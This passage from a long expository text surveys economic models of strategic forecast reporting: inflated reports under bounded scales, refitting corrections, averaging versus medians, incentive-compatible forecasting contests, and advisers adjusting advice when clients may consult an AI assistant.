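Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a predictor can inflate its reports. Kartik's paper proves that when the scale has a maximum, reports can no longer reveal every belief, however large the penalty for misreporting. Each belief needs an inflated report to distinguish it from lower beliefs, so some beliefs below the maximum already require the highest report, and no higher reports are left for the beliefs above them. In the equilibria that Kartik studies, predictors with low beliefs send distinct inflated reports, while those with high beliefs all make the highest claim available.

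In the earlier example of the firm that sells backup orders, with a bias of 10 points, evenly spread beliefs and k = 0.5, the dividing line is at a belief of about 76% under Kartik's formulas. When the firm's belief is below that line, the manager can decode every report. For example, a firm that believes 60% reports about 80%, and she subtracts the difference. When its belief is above the line, the firm always reports 100%. She can infer only that the belief lies between 76% and 100%, so she treats the report as 88%.

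That is just enough for her to order the $3,500 backup, which is worth buying only if the probability is above 87.5%. A firm therefore gets its order whether it believes 80% or 99%, although at 80% she would do better to wait.

Even so, the penalty for misreporting preserves most of the information. The manager's average squared distance from the firm's belief is about 0.0012, compared with 0.031 under cheap talk with the same bias. If the penalty is very small, that advantage disappears. Kartik shows that there is then generally an equilibrium in which reports reveal only which interval a belief falls in, as in cheap talk. Every predictor literally claims the maximum, and the wording of the claim indicates the interval. Letters of recommendation, which Kartik and colleagues mention as a case of inflated language, work roughly this way.

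### When predictors distort by different amounts

In all these cases, the reader knows how strongly the predictor wants to distort its reports. Frankel and Kartik (2021) drop that assumption in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, and refitting the correction then can't undo the distortion, even if the reporting scale has no limits.

Suppose a head office asks many regional managers how far next month's sales will be above or below their usual level, and sets their stock accordingly. Some managers want spare stock and exaggerate. Others earn a bonus for beating expectations and understate. The head office can't tell which managers are which. In Frankel and Kartik's notation, a manager reports

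x = η + mβγ

Here η is the manager's belief, which she would report if nothing depended on it. Her private tendency to distort is γ, which is positive if she wants a high figure and negative if she wants a low one. The head office gives reports a weight of β, and m measures how easy reports are to manipulate. The head office sets the stock to βx plus a constant and wants it to match η. Managers distort more when β is larger because their reports then have more effect.

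The formula follows from a trade-off like the department's. A manager gains mγ for each unit of extra stock and loses half the square of her distortion. Another unit of distortion therefore gains her mγβ and loses her x − η, so she chooses the distortion at which the two are equal.

Take the simplest numbers: m = 1, beliefs and tendencies that both have mean zero and variance 1, and no correlation between them. The constant is then zero. The variance of the reports is 1 + β², of which 1 comes from beliefs and β² from distortion. A regression of beliefs on reports therefore finds that the best weight is

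1/(1 + β²)

If the head office starts by taking reports at face value (β = 1), half of their variance is distortion and the regression gives a weight of 0.5. Managers distort less at that weight, so the next regression gives 0.8. The next two give 0.61 and 0.73, and the weight eventually settles at 0.682, where refitting no longer changes it.

The average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴, which is lowest at β = 0.590, not at that resting point. The table splits the error into two parts. One part comes from distortion in the reports and would remain even if the head office used them as well as possible. The other comes from giving the reports the wrong weight.

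| Weight on reports | Error from distorted reports | Error from the wrong weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (face value) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.682 (refitted) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.590 (committed) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0 (ignore reports) | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Taking reports at face value is no better than ignoring them. Lowering the weight below 0.682 helps because a small departure from the best-fitting weight adds little error, while any reduction makes the reports more truthful. Lowering it by 0.01 removes about 0.006 of the error from distortion and adds about 0.0004 from using the wrong weight. Each further reduction removes less error and adds more, until the two amounts are equal at a weight of 0.590.

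The result depends on differences between managers. If they all had the same γ, the head office could subtract the common distortion, and refitting would recover their beliefs in full. However, Frankel and Kartik prove a version of the result for identical agents on a scale with a ceiling. In that version, information is lost because reports pool at the top of the scale.

The advice also depends on what the head office wants to know. A college may value a student's skill at preparing for tests as well as her underlying ability, since both can help her in later courses. Frankel and Kartik show that the advice reverses once the tendency to distort makes up enough of what the user is trying to predict. A college should then rely on test scores more than the refitted rule does. With m = 1 and no correlation, this happens when the weight on that tendency exceeds about 38%.

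### Why underusing the data needs commitment

Once a head office settles on a weight of 0.590, managers distort their reports less, so a regression on the new reports gives a weight of 0.742. If the head office adopts that weight before the managers notice, its error falls from 0.289 to 0.258. Once they respond, the error rises to 0.370, and continued refitting leads back to 0.682. The head office can keep the weight at 0.590 only by rejecting a change that the latest data clearly support, which an analyst whose job is to minimize error on last month's figures will not do.

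Competition makes such restraint harder. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank among many rivals gains nothing by underusing credit scores, because borrowers will go on manipulating their scores for the other banks. The bank would only make worse loans than its competitors. A search engine with a large market share can benefit from restraint, because websites adapt to its rules in particular.

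When beliefs and tendencies are uncorrelated, the best committed weight is at least about 79% of the refitted weight, however easy manipulation is. The gain from commitment can be much larger when the two are strongly negatively correlated, so that people with low true values tend to exaggerate most. In an extreme case, the committed rule is almost perfect, while the refitted rule is hardly better than ignoring the data.

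To choose a committed weight, the user has to estimate how people will respond to it, but data gathered under one rule may be of little use for predicting responses under another. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) includes a model of people's responses in the estimation. The paper tests this approach in a field experiment in Kenya, using a smartphone app that imitated the digital loans common in the region.

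Slow refitting can substitute for a promise. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies a decision maker and a population that both learn over time. If the decision maker updates much more slowly than the population, people have time to adapt fully to each rule, so she can choose the rule with their response in mind, which makes her what game theorists call the leader. If she updates much faster, the population leads, because people can choose their behaviour knowing how she will react.

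Leading is not always better. In the example of the department and the finance office, the department inflates its report by 0.2 because it treats the current correction as fixed each time it chooses a report. Suppose instead that the finance office refits quickly enough to remove any inflation before it sets the budget, and that the department knows this. The budget will be $2.0 million whatever the department reports, so exaggerating would only add to the department's loss, and it does best to report honestly. Its loss falls from 0.03 to 0.01, and the budget is as accurate as before. Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method of predicting yes-or-no outcomes. When people can manipulate their data but not the true outcome, both sides prefer the equilibrium in which the population leads.

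A population that leads can also exploit a fast correction. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-hailing drivers who logged off together, waited for the platform's pricing program to raise fares in response to the shortage, and then logged back on. The drivers had to coordinate because one driver's absence would not have moved the price. Likewise, no single regional manager can noticeably change the weight that the head office applies to everyone, so each takes it as given, and even very fast refitting leaves them at 0.682.

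## What happens when a report is combined with other forecasts?

When a program averages several forecasts, the other forecasts act as the correction, and each predictor controls only a fraction of the result. With ten equally weighted forecasts, a predictor must change its report by ten points to move the average by one. A predictor that cares about the average has a reason to make such a change, but one that cares only about the score of its own report does not.

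Suppose two predictors estimate the chance that a supplier will deliver late, one at 0.6 and the other at 0.4, and their reports are averaged. Each wants the average to match its own estimate, perhaps because it trusts only that estimate. If both are honest, the average is 0.5. The first can raise it to 0.6 by reporting 0.8, and the second can then lower it to 0.4 by reporting 0. The first would now need to report 1.2 to restore 0.6, so it reports 1, the highest probability possible. The second stays at 0. The average is 0.5, as it was when both were honest, but the reports no longer show what either predictor believes.

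*Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that something similar happens with any number of predictors that have squared losses and want different averages. In equilibrium, at most one predictor reports anything other than the highest or lowest number available. If one does, the average is exactly what that predictor wants. For example, three predictors that want 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 report 0, 0.8 and 1, and the average is 0.6. The average would still be 0.6 if the last predictor wanted 0.7, so it doesn't reflect how far above 0.6 that predictor's estimate is.

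The predictors can reach this equilibrium without knowing each other's preferences, by taking turns responding to each other's latest reports. If they have to report at the same time, each one divides differences in its own estimate by its weight. With ten equally weighted predictors whose preferred averages are evenly spread between 0% and 100%, one that prefers 52% reports 70%. Any that prefer less than 45% report 0%, and any that prefer more than 55% report 100%. Nine in ten reports are therefore either 0% or 100%, and the average is little more than the share of predictors that reported 100%.

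### Why only limits stop the escalation

These predictors disagree about the right answer. *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games* (Rausser, Simon and Zhao, 2015) studies people who agree on what matters but want to slant the result. In one illustration, each member of a company board investigates one aspect of a project, such as its cost or risk, and learns that aspect's true score. The scores are independent draws from the same distribution. Everyone agrees that investment should depend on the average true score, but the board mechanically averages the reported scores.

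Member r also has a bias k, which the others know, and wants the result to exceed the true average by k. The members' biases all differ and add up to zero. Losses are squared, and misreporting costs nothing. If there are n members and no limits on reports, member r does best to add a fixed amount to the true score:

shift = n · k + (the total amount by which the others are expected to understate their scores)

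Rausser and colleagues call the first term exaggeration. It is multiplied by n because each report counts for only 1/n of the average. The second term, counter-exaggeration, offsets what the other forecasters are doing.

On a board of two, with true scores spread evenly from 0 to 10, the optimist has a bias of +1 and the pessimist a bias of −1. The optimist starts by adding 2 points and the pessimist by subtracting 2. Each then increases their shift to offset the other's, first to 4 points, then to 6, and so on. They can never settle, because the optimist wants the two shifts to add up to +2 and the pessimist wants a total of −2.

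Limits on the reports stop this. If the form accepts only numbers from 0 to 10, the optimist settles on adding about 6.3 points to the true score, and the pessimist on subtracting the same amount. The optimist then reports 10 for any true score above 3.7, and the pessimist reports 0 for any true score below 6.3. On average, the limits lower the optimist's reports by 2 points and raise the pessimist's by 2, which makes their demands compatible. In general, the average effects of the limits on any two members' reports must differ by n times the difference between their biases. Therefore, all members except possibly one reach a limit with positive probability.

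The exaggeration does no harm when neither member is at a limit, because the two shifts cancel and the average is correct. Errors arise when a member at a limit gives the same report for different scores. In this example, the average squared error is about 2.2, compared with zero for honest reports and 4.2 if the board ignored the reports and always used 5, so the exaggeration loses about half of the information.

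Stricter limits do not help. If the form accepted numbers from −5 to 15, both members would increase their shifts by 5 points and would reach a limit at exactly the same true scores. Rausser and colleagues show that limits narrower than the range of true scores can lose further information. They also find that adding a biased member improves the result if the biases are small enough and nobody would otherwise investigate that member's aspect.

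If reports have a lower limit but no upper limit, as prices do, the member with the largest upward bias gets the result she wants on average. Rausser and colleagues' best-known real example of the problem is LIBOR, an interest rate calculated by dropping the highest and lowest of banks' estimates of their own borrowing costs and averaging the rest. The banks had a stake in the rate, and charges of manipulation led to huge settlements.

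### Double correction without any conflict

Predictors can also have reason to exaggerate when they all want their average to be accurate. Suppose two experts are predicting the next flip of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias from 0% to 100% heads equally likely. Each expert privately sees a different earlier flip. An expert who sees heads believes that the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. If both see heads, the two flips together justify 3/4, but the average of their honest reports is still 2/3. Each expert stays closer to 1/2 because one flip is weak evidence, and averaging does not adjust for there being two flips.

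If the experts are judged by the average, they can correct this themselves by reporting 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. The average is then right in every case, including 1/2 when they see different results. Alternatively, the aggregator can extremize by multiplying the average's distance from 1/2 by 1.5, which turns 2/3 into 3/4. If both the experts and the aggregator make the correction, the forecast when both experts see heads is 7/8, which is too high.

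| Expert's report after heads | Aggregator's factor | Result after two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 1 | 66.7% |
| 75% | 1 | 75% |
| 66.7% | 1.5 | 75% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 87.5% |

The double correction is 12.5 points too high, which is worse than the 8.3-point error from making no correction. This can easily happen by accident if the aggregator fits the factor of 1.5 to old, honest forecasts while the experts notice that the published averages have been too cautious and adjust their own reports. If both sides then see that 87.5% is too high and withdraw their corrections, the result falls back to 66.7%.

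Agreeing on who extremizes prevents this. One reason to leave it to the aggregator is that the right factor depends on facts an expert may not know. With n experts who each see a different flip, the factor is 3n/(n + 2), which is 1.5 for two experts and 2.5 for ten. If they all see the same flip, it is 1. Neyman and Roughgarden recommend a factor of nearly √3 for large groups, but their guarantee applies only when each expert reports her own honest estimate, without extremizing it first. Leaving the job to the aggregator also keeps each report meaningful to anyone who reads it separately.

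Payment can support such an agreement. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, considers paying every forecaster according to the score of the final forecast. Each forecaster then does best by being honest if the others are honest, as long as whoever combines the reports does so correctly. In the coin example, someone who knows that each expert saw a different flip will turn two reports of 2/3 into 3/4, so the experts have no reason to exaggerate. However, Ban points out that people with no information can collect the same payment, and that a forecaster who knows another is distorting should compensate for it.

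### The median

Taking the median instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate in many cases. Suppose again that three predictors have targets of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for the combined forecast. If they report those numbers, the median is 0.6. The predictor with a target of 0.9 cannot raise the median by reporting 1, because 0.6 is still the middle report. It could change the median only by reporting less than 0.6, which would lower it. Likewise, the predictor with a target of 0.5 could only raise the median, and the median already matches the third predictor's target.

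The economist Hervé Moulin proved a general version of this in 1980. It requires the predictors to have single-peaked preferences, meaning that each has a favourite result and, on either side of it, never prefers a further result to a closer one. As *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) explains, Moulin's rules include medians with "phantom voters", fixed numbers that the designer adds to the reports.

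Exaggerating achieves little when reports are averaged. Li and colleagues' results imply that when three equally weighted predictors exaggerate, the average always equals the median of the three numbers they want and two phantom votes, at 1/3 and 2/3. A designer could get the same result from honest reports by using that median directly.

If the condition on preferences fails, a forecaster can gain by reporting something other than the final forecast she likes best. Suppose a consultant earns a fee only if the final forecast is decisive, so she likes 90% best but prefers 20% to 60%. The other two reports are 20% and 60%. Reporting 90% would make the median 60%, so she does better by reporting 10%, which makes it 20%.

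Moulin's result also assumes that the outcome each predictor wants doesn't depend on what the others know. That assumption fails for experts who only want the forecast to be accurate. Suppose three experts each see one flip of the coin, and the other two report honestly. An expert who sees heads can affect the median only if the others saw one head and one tail. In that case two of the three flips were heads, which justifies a forecast of 60%, so she does better to report 60% than her honest 67%.

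Taking the median discards information. If 100 experts each see a flip and report honestly, the median is 67% whether 55 or 90 of them saw heads. The average is 52% in the first case and 63% in the second. Someone who knows how the experts formed their beliefs can work out the correct forecasts, 55% and 89%, from these averages.

Medians are also harder to use for questions with several possible answers. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different one of three candidates and 10% to each of the others. The median for every candidate is 10%, so the probabilities add to 30% instead of 100%. An alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) shows that voters can sometimes gain a lot by misreporting under this rule, but only for very particular combinations of their preferences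 and the other votes.

### Why contests reward extreme reports

An organization may prefer to find the best forecaster rather than combine everyone's reports. The usual method is to give a prize to whoever has the best total score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of how this distorts reports. A forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival reports 90%. If she reports 80%, she wins only if the event does not happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95%, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises that chance to 80% even though her expected score is worse.

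Some contestants plan for this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the website Kaggle to predict US college basketball games. In an interview with the site, he said he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which exaggeration in contests makes a plain average more accurate. This is presumably because the exaggeration offsets the average's tendency to be too moderate, as it did with the coin. An aggregator who also extremizes would then risk correcting twice. According to Witkowski and colleagues, methods that extremize consistently beat plain averaging in practice, and these methods can use honest reports.

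A contest that picks its winner without using chance cannot make honesty strictly the best choice. The events being forecast have a finite number of possible outcomes, so there are finitely many sets of outcomes on which a report can win. Since there are infinitely many possible reports, at least two must win in exactly the same cases. A forecaster who believes one of them is just as likely to win by reporting the other.

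Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and one event, each forecaster's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) · (her score − the average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. This is a strictly proper score with a term subtracted that she cannot influence, so honesty maximizes her chance. In the example with the rival at 90%, she expects to win with probability 50.5% if she reports 80%, and 48.5% if she reports 100%.

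Another of their examples shows that the details of such a lottery matter. In it, the lottery compares four forecasters' scores in pairs, and each comparison counts for more when the two forecasters outside the pair report higher probabilities. Honesty would be best if those two reports were fixed, but they tend to be higher when the event is going to happen, because the forecasters making them have some information about it.

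In this example, the best-informed forecaster receives a signal that leads her to believe 0.8. She expects her score to have a weight of 0.6 if the event happens and 0.448 if it does not. Her best report is therefore

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.448) = 0.843

She exaggerates even though she knows she is the most accurate of the four. The lottery that subtracts the others' scores avoids this problem because their reports never change the weight on hers.

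### What honest contests cost

The result of a single lottery depends heavily on luck. Even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning among n forecasters, or 2% in a field of 100. Witkowski and colleagues reduce the role of luck by holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains the best choice as long as forecasters think that one event tells them nothing about the others.

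This can take a very large number of events. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) analyses a different lottery, in which a forecaster's chance of winning grows exponentially with her total score. The number of events needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, instead of somewhat faster than the number itself, but honesty is only approximately the best choice. The guarantee also covers events correlated in limited groups, such as elections in the same state.

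The proven bounds are still far from practical. With 100 forecasters and independent events, Frongillo and colleagues' formula requires about 390,000 events to ensure a 95% chance that the winner's accuracy is within 0.1 of the best. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average squared distance from the true probabilities, so 0.1 is a generous margin. The bound covers the worst case, so real contests may need far fewer events.

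Including many events in an ordinary forecasting contest does not always lead forecasters to report honestly, although many organizers assume it does. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample in which one forecaster knows that each event has, say, a 90% chance of going a particular way, while the others know nothing and believe 50%. The best forecaster can improve her chance of winning by reporting 70%. Against a rival who always reports 50%, she wins with honest reports if more than 70% of the events go the expected way, but if she reports 70%, she needs only more than 60% to do so.

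The incentive to hedge persists with any number of events, but it can be tiny. With 32 events and rivals who always report 50%, the honest forecaster wins about 99.9% of the time, so hedging can raise her chance of winning by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Monroe and colleagues also prove that two forecasters will both report nearly what they believe on every event if each is sufficiently uncertain about the other's reports and thinks the contest is close. With many other events still uncertain, a small change in the score on one event changes the chance of winning almost in proportion, so maximizing that chance is almost the same as maximizing the score. Halving the bound on their distortion takes roughly 16 times as many events. But if one forecaster is consistently better, a long series of events will separate their scores and bring back the incentive to distort.

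Monroe and colleagues expect the result to weaken with more contestants, because each has to beat the best of the others, which favours taking risks. They suggest that organizers reveal less on the leaderboard, so contestants do not know whether they are far ahead or behind.

### Weights based on past accuracy

An aggregator can keep updating each forecaster's weight instead of awarding one prize. A common method multiplies a forecaster's weight by e^(−ηL) after each event, where L is her Brier loss and η sets how quickly the weights change. A forecaster who wants as much weight as possible then has an incentive to misreport her belief. If η = 1 and she believes an event is 80% likely, she maximizes the expected value of this multiplier by reporting about 90%.

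The distortion comes from the exponential curve. If the aggregator multiplies the weight by 1 − ηL instead, the expected multiplier is highest when the expected loss is lowest, so the best report is 80%. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes updates that are linear in the loss as a general remedy for the incentive to misreport that standard updating methods give experts.

These linear rules were designed for experts who care only about their weight in the next round. An expert who looks further ahead might accept a lower weight now for a higher one later. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first method that makes honest reporting strictly best for such experts and still performs almost as well as the best of them in the long run.

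Before each new forecast, their program picks one expert at random for each past event and may give that expert a penalty point. The probability of a penalty is 1/2 plus a quarter of the expert's loss on that event. The program then follows only the expert with the fewest points. Since the probability rises linearly with the loss, an honest report minimizes the expert's chance of a penalty in every later round. As in the contests with many lotteries, this assumes that experts see the events as unrelated. It also assumes that they care only about being chosen, so it does not remove the incentive to misreport for an expert with a stake in the forecast itself.

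If the program receives every expert's report, its total extra loss compared with the best expert grows roughly with √(TN) for N experts and T forecasts. The extra loss per forecast therefore shrinks toward zero, but more slowly when there are many experts. If the program receives only the chosen expert's report each time, the total grows roughly with T^(2/3) · N^(1/3). Making eight times as many forecasts then divides the extra loss per forecast by 2, rather than by about 2.8.

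## What does a predictor do when its advice may be overridden?

An averaging program applies the same rule to every report, but a manager might pass one report on unchanged and lower the next. The predictor has to choose each report without knowing which she will do.

Suppose an analyst believes that a shop will sell 100 coats next month. His manager thinks analysts are too optimistic, so she subtracts 20 from a forecast whenever she has time to review it. The analyst wants the final number to be accurate and has a squared loss. If his belief is p and she subtracts d with probability π, the part of his expected loss that depends on his report r is

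(1 − π)(r − p)² + π(r − d − p)²

The expected loss is lowest at r = p + πd, where it equals π(1 − π)d². If the manager reviews half of all forecasts, a forecaster whose belief is 100 does best to report 110. The final number is then either 110 or 90, always 10 away from his belief, for a loss of 100. An honest report would match his belief half the time and end up 20 too low the other half, for an average loss of 200.

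| Chance that the manager subtracts 20 | Best report | Loss from the best report | Loss from an honest report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 105 | 75 | 100 |
| 50% | 110 | 100 | 200 |
| 75% | 115 | 75 | 300 |
| 100% | 120 | 0 | 400 |

The loss from the best report is highest when the probability of an override is 50%, because the predictor must then choose one number for two equally likely cases.

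Making a correction uncertain or secret does not by itself keep an analyst honest. If the manager subtracts a random amount, the analyst's best report is his belief plus the average amount he expects her to subtract, and the remaining loss is the variance of the amount subtracted. An analyst who has never seen the rule still has some expectation about it. He reports honestly only if he expects the correction to be zero on average, and a correction that really is zero on average can't remove a consistent bias.

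These results apply when the manager adjusts the analyst's number. If she sometimes discards it and uses her own, his report matters only when she keeps it, so he should still report his belief. This holds only if her decision to discard it doesn't depend on what he reports. Suppose she replaces any forecast above 105 with her own figure of 80. An analyst who believes the true value is 110 then does best to report 105, because that gives an error of 5 instead of 30.

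The same problem affects systems that recommend actions. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) shows that a system designed as if its recommendations were final can perform far worse when people follow only some of them. For example, a shortcut may save time only if the driver makes every turn, so a navigation app may do better to recommend the main road to a driver who ignores some of its instructions. The paper proposes a method that accounts for partial adherence.

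### An adviser with a predictable rival

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a professional adviser who expects that a client may ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. The adviser doesn't know whether the client will consult the assistant, but can predict its answer, for example by asking it the same question.

The client starts with her own estimate μ of some quantity and hears the adviser's number r. With probability π she also gets the assistant's number v. She weights each number by how precise she thinks its source is. If her own estimate has a precision of 1, the adviser a precision of A and the assistant a precision of B, her final estimate is

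(μ + A·r) / (1 + A) if she does not consult the assistant

(μ + A·r + B·v) / (1 + A + B) if she does

The adviser wants this estimate to be as close as possible to a target T, again with a squared loss. The target may be the adviser's honest estimate or a number that suits the adviser's employer. Liu and Sinchaisri show that the best recommendation is

r = T + (T − μ)/A + Δ(T − v)

The first term, T, is what the adviser would say if the client simply adopted the advice. The second offsets the client's own starting estimate. If she starts at 8, the target is 10 and A is 1, it adds 2, and without the assistant she averages 8 and 12 to get 10. The last term is the counter-shift, which moves the advice away from the assistant's answer. Its strength is

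Δ = (1 + 1/A) · πt / ((1 − π)(1 + t)² + π)

where t = B/(1 + A) is relative trust, the weight on the assistant compared with the combined weight on the adviser and the client's own estimate.

Suppose A and B are both 1, the chance of consultation is 50%, the target and the client's own estimate are both 10, and the assistant's answer is 6. Then t is 0.5 and Δ is about 0.31, so the adviser says 11.23. A client who doesn't consult the assistant ends up at 10.62, and one who does ends up at 9.08. The adviser's expected loss is 0.62, compared with 0.89 if the adviser had said 10.

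The best advice would be 10 if the adviser knew that the client would not consult the assistant, and 14 if consultation were certain, since the average of 10, 14 and 6 is 10. At a 50% chance of consultation, the best compromise is closer to 10 than to 14 because the adviser's number has a weight of 1/2 without consultation and only 1/3 with it. An exaggeration therefore moves the client further when it is unwanted than when it is needed. In the coat example, the report has the same influence in both cases, so the best report is exactly halfway between the two extremes.

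The counter-shift grows as consultation becomes more likely, because the compromise moves toward 14. Its relation to trust is less simple, as varying B in the same example shows.

| Precision the client attributes to the assistant (B) | Relative trust (t) | Best advice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10.36 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.23 | 0.62 |
| 2.83 | 1.41 | 11.66 | 2.34 |
| 20 | 10 | 10.66 | 6.56 |

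An assistant that the client barely trusts needs little offsetting. If she trusts it almost completely, offsetting it would mislead her too much in the case where she doesn't consult it. At B = 20, the adviser would have to say 90 to bring a client who consults the assistant back to 10, and a client who didn't consult it would end up at 50. The adviser therefore mostly stops offsetting the assistant and gives nearly honest advice, which suits the client who didn't consult it. The counter-shift is largest when t = 1/√(1 − π), so the peak moves toward higher trust as consultation becomes more likely. If consultation is certain, the counter-shift keeps growing with trust.

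After the best possible shift, the adviser's expected loss is

π(1 − π)t² / ((1 − π)(1 + t)² + π) · (T − v)²

This disappears when the client's behaviour is certain, as the loss in the coat example does. In the example with A = B = 1, it is largest when the chance of consultation is 60%.

If the adviser can only partly predict the assistant's answer, the expected answer replaces v in the formula for the best advice, and the unpredictable part adds to the loss. The loss also rises if the client thinks the assistant can use facts about her that the adviser lacks. If she attributes half of her uncertainty to such facts, the best advice in the example rises from 11.23 to 12.29 and the loss from 0.62 to 1.27.

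A penalty for departing from a standard recommendation has the opposite effect on the advice. If that recommendation is 10 and the penalty is 0.18 times the squared departure, the adviser says about 10.6. An adviser who must say 10 can try to become more credible instead. Raising A from 1 to 3, perhaps by obtaining a certificate, would cut the loss under honest advice from 0.89 to 0.32, which is lower than the loss with the exaggeration.

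### An experiment with 69 city managers

Liu and Sinchaisri tested how people combine such advice in an online game for a university course. The 69 participants played city managers over 32 rounds. In each round they forecast a number, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive, then saw advice and could revise their forecast. The game attributed the advice to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, though the researchers had written all the numbers beforehand. The city's system represented the adviser in the model.

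When participants saw advice from both AI sources, they based their final forecasts on an average weight of 0.35 for their own first estimate, 0.37 for the city's system and 0.28 for the personal assistant. Relative trust was therefore about 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.60).

In ten of the rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the assistant's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and ten seconds, but in only 20% of rounds with a ten-character code and eight seconds. The harder codes always came later in the game, so fatigue may have contributed. Twenty participants never obtained the advice, and three obtained it every time. An adviser who could tell these groups apart could give each its own recommendation and avoid most of the loss from compromise.

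The final rounds tested a simple counter-shift. The city's system gave a number as far from the true outcome as the assistant's, but on the other side. For example, if the outcome was 500 and the assistant's number was 440, the system's number was 560. Participants who averaged the two would have been exactly right. Participants' average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the system's advice was unadjusted. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5, so the experiment doesn't establish that the counter-shift helped. The counter-shift also relied on the true outcome, which a real adviser would not know.

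The simple counter-shift does not account for the participant's own estimate, which had about a third of the weight. Suppose a participant with the average weights first estimates 580 in the example above. Honest advice of 500 would bring her final forecast to 511, but the counter-shift to 560 would bring it to 533. Her own error already offsets the assistant's, so the best advice is about 470, which is below the truth, while the counter-shift is above it. If she had first estimated 420, the counter-shift would have helped, moving her final forecast from 455 to 477.

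### Clients who see through the advice

The client in Liu and Sinchaisri's model takes 11.23 as the adviser's sincere estimate. If she knew the formula and the numbers in it, she could work back to the adviser's actual estimate of 10. But if she had consulted the assistant, she would average that 10 with her own 10 and the assistant's 6, and arrive at 8.67. The adviser would still want to raise her estimate and would exaggerate more, which leads to the same escalation as repeatedly refitting a correction.

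This can happen even if the adviser is sincere, because the adviser and the client disagree about how much weight the assistant's answer deserves. The adviser's target of 10 gives it none, while the client gives it a third. If the adviser accepted the client's weights and knew that she would consult the assistant, the target would be 8.67, and she would reach it if the adviser honestly advised 10.

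The escalation can stop if some clients take advice at face value, as it did for the stock analyst with credulous investors. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) find in *Naive audience and communication bias* that a biased sender also conveys more precise information to a reader who may be naive than to one who is certain to reason strategically.

People do exaggerate more when they know about a rival adviser, although perhaps not for the reason in the model. In an experiment in *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015), advisers knew that 301 of the 900 dots in a grid were filled and earned money if their client overestimated that number. The client saw only nine of the dots. Among advisers who knew that the client would also hear from an unbiased second adviser, 78.7% exaggerated by at least 10 dots, compared with 50.5% of the others. In a second experiment, advisers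 also exaggerated more when the client merely had the option of buying a second opinion.

Sah and Loewenstein suggest that advisers behave this way because a second opinion gives them an excuse to be selfish. Advisers who wanted to offset the second opinion would do the same, but Sah and Loewenstein doubt that this is the main explanation, because advisers who knew of the second adviser also said they cared less about helping the client. Advisers exaggerated less when they knew the second adviser was well informed and easy to consult, which Sah and Loewenstein attribute partly to fear of exposure.

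Liu and Sinchaisri's formula also implies that, for a given relative trust in the assistant, an adviser exaggerates more when the client trusts the adviser less, because each point of exaggeration then moves the client less. *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 120 participants advised a client on which of two urns held a coin. The participants overstated their confidence more when the client was ignoring them than when she had chosen them as her adviser.

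### Overrides and the effort to be accurate

Some overrides give a predictor less reason to gather information. In the coat example, if the manager discards 40% of the analyst's forecasts, research is worth 40% less to him because it helps only when she keeps his number. A reward based on his raw report would avoid this problem. If she instead sometimes subtracts 20, his expected loss is his uncertainty about sales plus π(1 − π)d², and research reduces that uncertainty by as much as it would if nobody changed his forecast.

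Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a boss and a subordinate who investigates possible projects. The boss overrules his recommendation whenever she has learned enough to choose for herself, and the more often she overrules him, the less he gains from investigating. Giving him the right to decide increases his effort, but he may then choose projects that suit him better than her. He also works harder if she keeps her authority but is too busy to investigate much. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, apply this trade-off to the choice between a human and an AI decision maker. An organization may leave a decision to a person, even if the AI's choices match the organization's goals better, because the person would otherwise have less reason to learn.

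An intervention can also change the outcome and leave the forecast alone. If a central bank could always bring inflation to exactly 2%, forecasters could predict 2% without doing any research. Nieto-Barthaburu (2023), in *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention*, models a less extreme case. A policy-maker has her own information about economic pressures and offsets part of them, without looking at the forecast. The forecaster decides how much information to buy before he makes his prediction. Leaving out terms that he can't affect, his expected loss is

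(1 − mH)² / (c + n) + the cost of n

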